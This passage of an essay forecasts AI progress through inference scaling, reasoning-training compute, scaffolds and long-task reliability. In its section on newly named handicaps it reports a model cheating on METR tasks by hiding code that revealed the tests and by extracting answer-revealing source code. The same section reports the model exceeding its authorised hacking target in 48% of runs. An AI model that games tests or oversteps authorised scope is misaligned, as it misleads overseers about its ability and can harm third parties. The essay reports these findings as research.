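Squaring the 1,000 also magnifies any error in it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models of different sizes on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match models trained with 10²⁵ operations that used 111,000. The smaller models therefore needed 14 times as much thinking to make up for 10 times less training. At that rate, making up for 100 times less training would take about 200 times as much thinking. Ord's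 rule then gives about 43,000 instead of a million, which is still far more than any developer could afford.

The slope of the training line matters even more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read it from a few points on charts without units, for models whose developer had little reason to use reasoning compute efficiently. Epoch AI also cites a much smaller experiment in which one reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of another. If developers doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, a tenfold increase in reasoning training would help as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, and the million-fold figure would fall to a thousand-fold. I think the million-fold figure describes OpenAI's early methods and is a poor guide to what later methods can do.

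Even under Ord's rule, reasoning training improved models a lot for the compute it used while developers were doing very little of it. Each row of this table represents the same improvement under that rule, about as much as letting a model think three times as long.

| Growth in reasoning training, as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
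| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that reasoning training had already grown about a millionfold by late 2025 while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean building five datacentres of the same size for every chip in the original, then using five years of the world's electricity. He expected another jump or two from increases of 10 or 100 times, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

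### When reasoning training meets the compute frontier

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI tried to estimate when reasoning training would use too much compute to keep scaling so quickly. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, using ten times as much compute for reasoning training. If that pace continued, reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest complete training runs. After that, it couldn't keep growing faster than total training compute.

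You had little evidence of how much compute reasoning training used at the start. The best public evidence came from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's. Its reasoning training used about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million, 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times more. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. You expected the gap to close by about 2026.

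In this projection, compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months, or three orders of magnitude a year, but performance rose much more slowly. Once reasoning training caught up with total training compute, it could grow only as fast as that total, which was then growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude keeps raising performance by the same number of points, the yearly gain from scaling reasoning training falls by four-fifths.

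In You's view, progress might slow, and developers might run short of suitable problems to train on even before compute becomes the limit. But if better data and algorithms caused most of the progress so far, reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, applied the same idea to time horizons later in 2025. Nesov thought the recent acceleration in METR's trend plausibly came from reasoning training catching up with pretraining in scale. If so, and if the catching-up ended soon, the old trend would resume from a higher level. Nesov estimated that this one-time shift would move the trend forward by less than a year.

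The size of that shift depends on how long the faster growth lasts. Suppose time horizons double every four months while reasoning training catches up, and every seven months before and after. A year of catching up would produce three doublings instead of about 1.7, and the extra 1.3 would have taken nine months at the old pace. Sixteen months of catching up would put time horizons a full year ahead of the old trend.

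### What happened to the forecasts

The forecast about compute has held up fairly well, as far as outsiders can tell. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, after a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same base. These ratios don't give the absolute amounts, and there are no equivalent public figures for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

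Developers are also paying for more tasks to train on. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings in which models attempt tasks and receive rewards. Such spending makes a shortage of tasks less likely to stop reasoning training soon, but it adds a large cost that counting chips would not include.

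The slowdown hadn't appeared by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose from 136.6 at o1-mini's release to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, then to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of nearly 15 points a year in both periods. METR's time horizons also kept growing. Globaïa, a site that charts METR's data, puts the doubling time at 129 days from 2023 to April 2026. Counting from o1's release, that pace had put time horizons about a year ahead of the old seven-month doubling trend by April, so Nesov's limit of less than a year already looked too low.

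This doesn't show that reasoning training itself kept its early pace. SemiAnalysis reports that 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models came from post-training and more reinforcement-learning compute alone, and that OpenAI has since fixed problems with its pretraining. New base models may therefore have produced some of the later gains, just as reasoning training became expensive. Better training methods may have helped too. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI, similarly argued in early 2026 that returns to each thing developers scale up eventually fall, but overall progress can stay steady as long as they find something else to scale. On that account, each gain is one-time, but developers have so far kept finding new ones.

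### Later models get more from long thinking

If letting models think for longer were a one-time gain, the first few reasoning models would have captured most of it. Later models would give better answers at every length but would not benefit from longer budgets than their predecessors did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and two universities, tests this directly. It covers three successive models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

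They gave every model the same scaffold and a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's context filled up, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also submit answers repeatedly, in some runs learning whether each was correct and in others getting no such feedback. These are the average gains from raising the budget above the usual level:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points |
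|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

Longer thinking helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Scores on the medical benchmark barely changed after a 600-fold increase in thinking. Models could already think at length on the software benchmarks, so the small gains there don't mean that thinking is useless for software.

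On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, and usually solved them more reliably, but they saved tokens less consistently. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, however, and McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submitted answer was right, whereas a real user may not know which answer to trust. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they weren't.

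Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern in a larger collection of benchmark results. The token budget at which scores peaked generally grew from one half-year to the next, so later models could think usefully for longer. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend, and returns diminished in every period.

OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more inference compute at a higher price, provide a little more evidence. On Epoch AI's index, the Pro version outscored the ordinary version by 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges are several points wide, so this pattern may be noise. The ordinary versions improved by 8.7 points over the same series, so most of the progress was available without paying for Pro.

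All this weakens the case for treating reasoning training as merely an inefficient substitute for thinking time. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours reported several AI researchers' objection that older models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models thought, while newer ones can complete tasks that would take a person hours. Ord's exchange rate between training and thinking doesn't capture that difference, because no amount of thinking would let the older model match the newer one.

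Epoch AI agrees with the researchers that reasoning training lets models do such tasks, and with Ord that they usually need long outputs to do so. Longer thinking then seems to fit the intermediate view best. Each model can benefit from only a limited amount of it, and a better model can benefit from more, whether it improved through pretraining or further reasoning training.

### What longer thinking costs

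In January 2026, 80,000 Hours gave the case for treating longer thinking as a one-off gain. Companies could afford to go from no thinking time to about a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give ordinary questions ten or a hundred minutes. 80,000 Hours added that some agents already cost about as much as a human software engineer for the same work, so another tenfold increase would make no economic sense.

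Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this conflates two causes of rising bills. Redwood's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from February 2026, separates spending more on the same task from doing larger tasks. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If one model does an hour's work for $3 and a later one does ten hours' work for $30, the bill has risen tenfold, but both models cost 3% as much as the person. Developers can repeat this growth for as long as models can handle larger tasks. If the later model instead spends $30 on the same one-hour task, the cost rises from 3% to 30% of the person's, and another tenfold increase would make the model more expensive than the person.

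Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from AI systems completing larger tasks at a roughly constant share of what a human would cost. He made exceptions for some results, such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more thinking per problem. His charts illustrate the idea with invented numbers, so they aren't evidence for it.

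METR's public data provide a better test because they include token counts for individual runs. Successful runs on tasks close to each model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of the human cost, and this share showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Capping spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely changed the pace of progress, and time horizons still doubled about every three months.

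These costs are estimates from token counts and list prices, and successful runs may be unusually cheap. Including failed runs raised the cost of some early reasoning models but still produced no upward trend. Ord got much higher estimates from METR's data by dividing the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. That budget has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the result overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours typically cost $1.29, while Ord's method used a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. I find the lower figures more convincing on whether companies can afford this work, and they support Greenblatt.

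The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance is also falling quickly. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper hardware. At the top of that range, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

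Other estimates are far higher. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's cost per question for the same score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, fell from $4,500 to $11 in a year. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data gave 27 and 32,000. Cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in real use, so I would rely on the lower end of these estimates. Even a fivefold yearly decline is enough to make a frontier result affordable soon after it first appears.

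The computing capacity available for thinking is growing as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, as of November 2026. At that rate, developers could repeat the original thirtyfold increase in thinking in a little over two years if the number of tasks and the compute needed for a given amount of thinking stayed the same. More efficient models would shorten the wait, and growing demand would lengthen it. The first increase took only months because models started with almost no thinking.

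How much thinking is worth buying also depends on the task. Cameron and Hill-Smith (2026), in *Trends in AI*, reported that some models used over $20 of tokens on a single commercial due-diligence task, which is expensive for a chatbot answer but very little for a consultant's analysis. METR (2026) has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its first example is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that can find the next improvement for less is still worth running, even if it gains less from each extra dollar.

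If agents work at 3% of the human cost, developers could spend about 33 times as much per task before agents cost as much as humans, but the extra spending might not achieve much. Greenblatt guessed that, once the easy returns are gone, eight times as much inference compute might double a model's time horizon on tasks that are easy to check. At that rate, 33 times the spending would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long, equal to seven months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Developers can make this increase only once, though each fall in the price of inference compute would leave room for more.

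## The argument that each advance exposes a new handicap

Reasoning models arrived while the press was reporting that larger pretraining runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had produced disappointing results. That timing fits either view of unhobbling. Developers may have narrowly avoided a slowdown by finding one more large handicap to remove. Or, as the recurring view holds, they may turn to a new idea whenever the current one starts to yield less, in which case a slowdown was never very likely.

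Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* offers some historical support for this argument. In 2020, Patel would have been certain that a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Researchers had expected general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning to be enough for AGI, which Patel defines as completely automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Models acquired all three, but people still do those jobs. Patel expected this to happen again by 2030, when models would have made great progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but would still lack some further "X, Y, and Z".

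Two of those three bottlenecks gave way mainly to better base models, however. GPT-3 could learn from a few examples because OpenAI had trained a much larger network. Only reasoning owed much to work done after pretraining. Patel's history therefore shows that bottlenecks recur, which is a weaker claim than that unhobbling recurs. The stronger claim needs four premises:

1. At any level of ability, a few bottlenecks hold back most of a model's usefulness.
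2. Removing one bottleneck makes the next worth removing.
3. Stronger base models make fixes work that failed on weaker ones.
4. The new gains are as large as the old ones.

The third premise alone supports only the intermediate view, and without the fourth the total gain could still be small.

### Why one fix can raise the value of another

Suppose a job needs both memory and computer use. A model's memory is good enough for 20% of the work and its computer use for 50%, and the two limits are independent, so it can do 10% of the job. If developers fix computer use first, the model can do 20% of the job, a gain of 10 points. If they fix memory first, the model can do 50% of the job, and fixing computer use then adds 50 points, five times as much as it did while memory was still a handicap.

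This argument works only when a job needs both the ability that was fixed and the one still lacking. If one can substitute for the other, fixing the first makes the second less valuable. A model also can't do more than 100% of a job, so new handicaps keep mattering only if people keep giving models harder work.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, illustrates both effects. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and are scored on how many actions they take compared with the number people need. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 13.3% on the public games. The test's standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the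 reasoning and summarised long histories, the same model scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The first two premises fit this case well. Two settings accounted for about two-thirds of the higher score. A model from 2022 had no private reasoning, so losing that reasoning became a handicap only after developers trained models to think before acting. But the fault was in the test's software. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already kept the model's reasoning, so their users gained nothing from the discovery.

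In later results for a stronger model, better memory removed almost all the benefit of another fix, more reasoning effort. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares the standard scaffold with one that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises its history. Under the standard scaffold, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum took the model's score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the better memory, the same change took it from 98.0% to 98.6%. The score could hardly rise further, but the model clearly no longer needed maximum effort to do well, because much of the extra reasoning under the standard scaffold had been making up for lost memory.

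### The 2024 list in late 2026

Aschenbrenner named five handicaps in *Situational Awareness* before anyone had fixed them, so his list is a useful test of the second premise. If removing one handicap exposes another, developers should have found new ones as they worked through the list.

**Little thinking before answering.** Developers have removed this one. GPT-6 Astra has settings that range from no reasoning to maximum effort.

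Models' inability to use a computer is mostly gone on benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop computer tasks, compared with 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The scores include partial credit, so Astra didn't necessarily finish 73% of the tasks. They also cover only tasks that work without internet access. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work in the same announcement, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%.

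Aschenbrenner wanted models to move beyond short exchanges, so that one could go away for a day or a week and return with a long report or finished code. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at about 11.3 hours. That is more than a day's work for a skilled person, and the uncertainty range runs from 5 hours to 40, a full working week. Aschenbrenner also wanted models to consult people along the way. In Codex, Astra can ask the user a question and carry on with the parts of the job that don't depend on the reply.

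Developers have partly fixed models' lack of long-term memory. In Codex, Astra keeps notes when its context fills up and can search what it saw earlier. This helps on a long project, but taking notes doesn't change the model.

Astra can follow a company's templates and match a user's writing style, but Aschenbrenner had more in mind when he described GPT-4 as lacking personalisation. He compared it with a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read any company documents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. Missing background knowledge may be part of the reason, though the result doesn't show which ability the models lacked.

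Two and a half years after Aschenbrenner's essay, developers have removed one handicap, mostly removed two and partly removed two more. They have a year left until his deadline at the end of 2027.

### Handicaps named since

Cheating wasn't on the 2024 list. METR detected more of it from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. How METR treats such runs changes the result enormously:

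| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, but they show how much could depend on fixing the cheating. If training led the model to solve those tasks honestly, its measured horizon would rise far above 11 hours. A model that stopped cheating but failed the tasks would be more trustworthy, with the same measured horizon.

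OpenAI's Astra announcement describes several other problems that mostly affect agents. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs on a test of very hard or impossible hacking tasks. Earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task correction as a new goal and dropped the original request. Each time an agent summarised a long session, it could lose the details of why an earlier repair had failed.

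These problems support the second premise. A chatbot that answers in a single message can't tamper with hidden tests or stray onto another company's server, and it has no debugging session from a week earlier to forget. Such failures became worth fixing only after developers got agents to work for hours. Developers also fixed at least one of them quickly, since Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the same hacking test.

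Other supposedly new handicaps were already known when the list was written. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 interview that unreliability would be the most likely reason for language models to disappoint economically. Continual learning is largely a more demanding version of the memory that Aschenbrenner said models lacked. Counting either handicap as new would overstate the supply of new ones.

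### Do stronger models gain more from the same fix?

Aschenbrenner thought a full remote worker would probably need a base model somewhat better than GPT-4, though possibly not much better. If the third premise is right, agent scaffolds that did little for GPT-4 should do more for its successors.

Successive models do better in the same scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives results on SWE-bench, the set of real software repairs. With the SWE-agent scaffold and some added tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% and Claude Opus 4 solved 73.2%. In the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. But these figures don't show whether the scaffold became more useful, because the later models might have improved just as much without it. Anthropic had also changed more than the base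 model, so some of the improvement came from unhobbling.

A proper test compares the same two scaffolds on a weak model and a strong one. On software repairs, a better scaffold usually helps the stronger model less. The survey's scores for GPT-4o range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (2026) likewise finds that more complex scaffolds beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 and 13.6 percentage points at the start of its comparison and by less as the models get stronger, though the decline wasn't smooth in one model family. The paper suggests there is a threshold, with very weak models unable to use a complex scaffold reliably and very strong ones able to solve most of the problems without it.

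Some of this pattern would appear even if a scaffold were worth the same to every model. On the curve behind Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a slope of 1, a fix that adds one unit of capability has these effects:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| Middling | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Strong | 88% | 95% | 7 points |

Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, is one way to allow for this. The best scaffold doubled GPT-4o's odds of success relative to the worst, but raised Opus's odds by only 27%. The shrinkage on software repairs is therefore real, and the scaffold's true effect on Opus is probably even smaller, because the lowest score came from the older of the two Opus models.

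*HarnessX* (2026) shows the role of headroom more clearly. Its system uses Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite the scaffold, or harness, around another model over several rounds, and the gains depended heavily on how much room that model had left to improve. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the small model Qwen3.5-9B started at 53% and gained 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11. On a customer service test, Qwen started at 93.5% and gained 1.1 points, while the larger GPT-5.4 gained 14.5.

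Stronger models tend to gain more from scaffolds than weaker models do on harder and more open-ended work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace, who compared three scaffolds on five models using GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web searches. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the most capable model gained most on the harder questions. The paper also cites a comparison of ten models by Hu and colleagues, in which more capable models benefited less from a richer scaffold on software repairs but more on open-ended work across a whole code repository.

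ARC-AGI-3 provides the most striking case of growth, because OpenAI and ARC Prize made nearly the same change to the scaffold for two successive models:

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Reasoning kept and history summarised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 81 points |

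The first and last rows start from similar scores, so room for improvement can't explain why Astra gained three times as much. Astra also played a different set of games, which ARC Prize keeps mostly private, but those are probably harder, since Sol scored only 7.8% on them with the standard scaffold. Astra's standard scores are erratic at low effort, and it scored 35.2% with no reasoning at all, but even measured from that score it gained 61 points. The third premise predicts Astra's larger gain, because a model that learns more from each game has more to lose when a scaffold makes it forget.

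### Scaffolds that the next model doesn't need

More elaborate scaffolds had already achieved similar scores with weaker models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold in which models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% with this scaffold. The scoring was somewhat generous, since any game with a score below 80 got a second run at higher effort and the better result counted. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from a baseline of about 30% to 100% on the public games, using an agent with persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck.

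In July, Sol scored above 95% only with a special scaffold that wrote programs. By September, Astra could reach that level with little more than its own reasoning and a summary of earlier moves. Zeng and colleagues had achieved early what a better model would soon have achieved anyway. A forecaster who adds the whole gain from the July scaffold to the whole gain from the September model counts much of the same improvement twice.

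*DarwinX* (2026), which describes another system for improving scaffolds automatically, makes a similar point about training. Once a model has learned a behaviour, the part of the scaffold that used to supply it becomes "dead weight". *DarwinX* took a scaffold developed with a GPT model and tested it on Claude Opus, but didn't measure how much of a scaffold remains useful after a developer replaces the base model. If most of it remains useful, developers can keep building on earlier work. Otherwise they have to redo some of that work with each release, and frequent scaffold improvements may add little to the long-run trend.

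Some scaffolds may stay useful however well developers train the model inside them. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trains models to imitate the combined behaviour of a base model and a scaffold that lets it backtrack from mistakes. A trained model the same size as the base model can match a simple version of this combination. In a more demanding theoretical setting, the paper proves that no model of that size can, under standard assumptions about how much computation the model can do.

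### Commercial agents and a plain loop

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the most obvious candidates for scaffolds that produced large recent gains. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay criticizing METR's measurements, credits them with much of the progress people noticed in real work. It argues that METR uses its own scaffolds, which are almost certainly worse, and so misses this progress.

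METR (2026) compared two of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe gets advice before each step, generates several possible actions and picks the one with the highest rating. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then resampled the results many times. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Less formal tests with three other models between April and November 2025 hadn't found major improvements.

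A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, since giving Claude Code four times as many barely changed its preliminary time horizon. METR thought better prompts might help moderately. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, and Opus in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end after the plan had stopped making sense.

The essay and METR's result can both be partly right. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in and give directions, while in METR's tasks the model works alone. A scaffold can make it much easier to work with a model without helping the model do more by itself. METR compared these products with a loop that already had tools, so its results don't count against the value of having a loop. They suggest that the large gain came from putting a competent model in a loop, and that later refinements have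 added little on self-contained software tasks. METR found much the same with GPT-4, when its elaborate scaffold added a statistically insignificant 8 points.

### Are the new gains as large as the old ones?

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most early techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, but nobody has applied the same measure to persistent notes, training against cheating or the latest scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a recent fix can make a huge difference on one benchmark, while METR's comparison shows that extensive commercial engineering can make no measurable difference on another.

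Results on paid work don't settle the question either. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the rise can't be attributed to the models or the scaffolds alone. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 8.3% and 6.3% in the same round, which suggests the choice of model mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

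Even if each fix helps less than earlier ones did, developers may find fixes faster because models can now do some of the searching, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for *HarnessX*. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which studies strong models that write scaffolds for weaker ones, expects better scaffolds to help improve models, and better models to design better scaffolds. On SWE-bench, the automatic rewriting in *HarnessX* added 11 to 18 points. Those gains came from tasks with clear scores, though, and it's harder to search for a scaffold that makes a model easier to work with.

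### Calling any improvement an unhobbling

Defenders of the recurring view can describe any improvement, after the fact, as the removal of a handicap. If a new model has better memory or judgement, they can say its predecessor was handicapped by the lack of it. By this definition, unhobbling continues for as long as AI improves at all, so the view makes no prediction that could fail.

Patel's "X, Y, and Z" predicts that something will still be missing in 2030 but doesn't name it, so only the arrival of AGI would prove the prediction wrong. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that wouldn't show that models had a specific handicap to remove, because they might need to be better at everything. Supporters of the one-time view can similarly avoid being proved wrong by calling every new fix the last big one.

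Aschenbrenner's list is more informative because he wrote down the handicaps, the expected result and a date in advance. Others could do the same today by naming a handicap, proposing a fix, estimating its effect on a specific test, and then applying it without changing the base model. A gain would support their claim that the base model already had the ability. If the gain appeared only after a new pretraining run, it would be at least partly due to the new base model.

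### When the next bottleneck needs research

A more practical worry is that the next handicap won't have a simple fix, though most of the early ones did. Step-by-step prompting needed no training, and OpenAI could triple its ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings. Patel expected continual learning to take much longer, with a first version within about a year but another 5 to 10 years of work before models could learn as people do.

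Patel illustrates the difficulty with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a microscope slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but points out that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and that any job contains hundreds of small judgements like this. Each may be cheap to fix, but fixing them all separately could cost more than hiring a person. A general fix would require a model that learns from experience, which is a research problem.

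Research could still remove such a bottleneck eventually, but forecasters would have to allow for longer waits. Suppose unhobbling adds 5 points to an index every year. After five years, the total is the same as if a single gain of 25 points had arrived at the end of the fifth year, but after four years the steady path is 20 points ahead. The recurring view supports extending a trend only if fixes arrive often enough to keep it smooth, which is a stronger claim than that fixes will keep arriving.

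The best evidence against the view would come from a strong base model that stayed the same for a year or more while developers worked hard to improve everything around it. If its scores on difficult, open-ended tasks stopped rising long before the maximum, developers would have run out of useful fixes for that model. To count against recurrence across generations, each new base model would also have to reach that plateau sooner or after smaller gains. METR's comparison already points against recurrence for self-contained software tasks, but the results on open-ended repository work and ARC-AGI-3 point toward it.

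## Reliability over long tasks

Errors that hardly matter in a short exchange can ruin a long task. An agent can complete much longer tasks just by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do. Growth in time horizons might therefore come largely from developers removing one source of error after another. How long that growth can continue depends on which errors remain.

### A constant rate of failure

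The simplest model comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. With a failure rate of r per hour, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

p(t) = e^(−rt)

The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / r, or 0.69/r, and the 80% horizon is 0.22/r, so the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

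When Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents, they fit about as well overall as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others, even though they have one adjustable number instead of two. Ord hadn't yet run a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 3.9 close enough to the predicted 3.1, given the noise. The model didn't fit people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would have put their success rate at 12 hours below 1%.

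In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton added a second number, k, to the curve:

p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. As models improved, s grew but k hardly changed.

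The choice of curve matters most when work must be very reliable. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while k = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

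### Bad luck or missing ability

Agents may not become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and the successes on very long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Averaging over easy and hard tasks therefore makes the failure rate appear to fall, even if it's constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't rule it out. For any curve like METR's, some mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve with a failure rate that rises within each task.

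If each task has its own constant failure rate r, an attempt at a task of length t succeeds with probability e^(−rt). Two attempts both succeed with probability e^(−2rt), the same as one attempt at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. Requiring four successes in a row should then make the 50% horizon four times shorter, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon became only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

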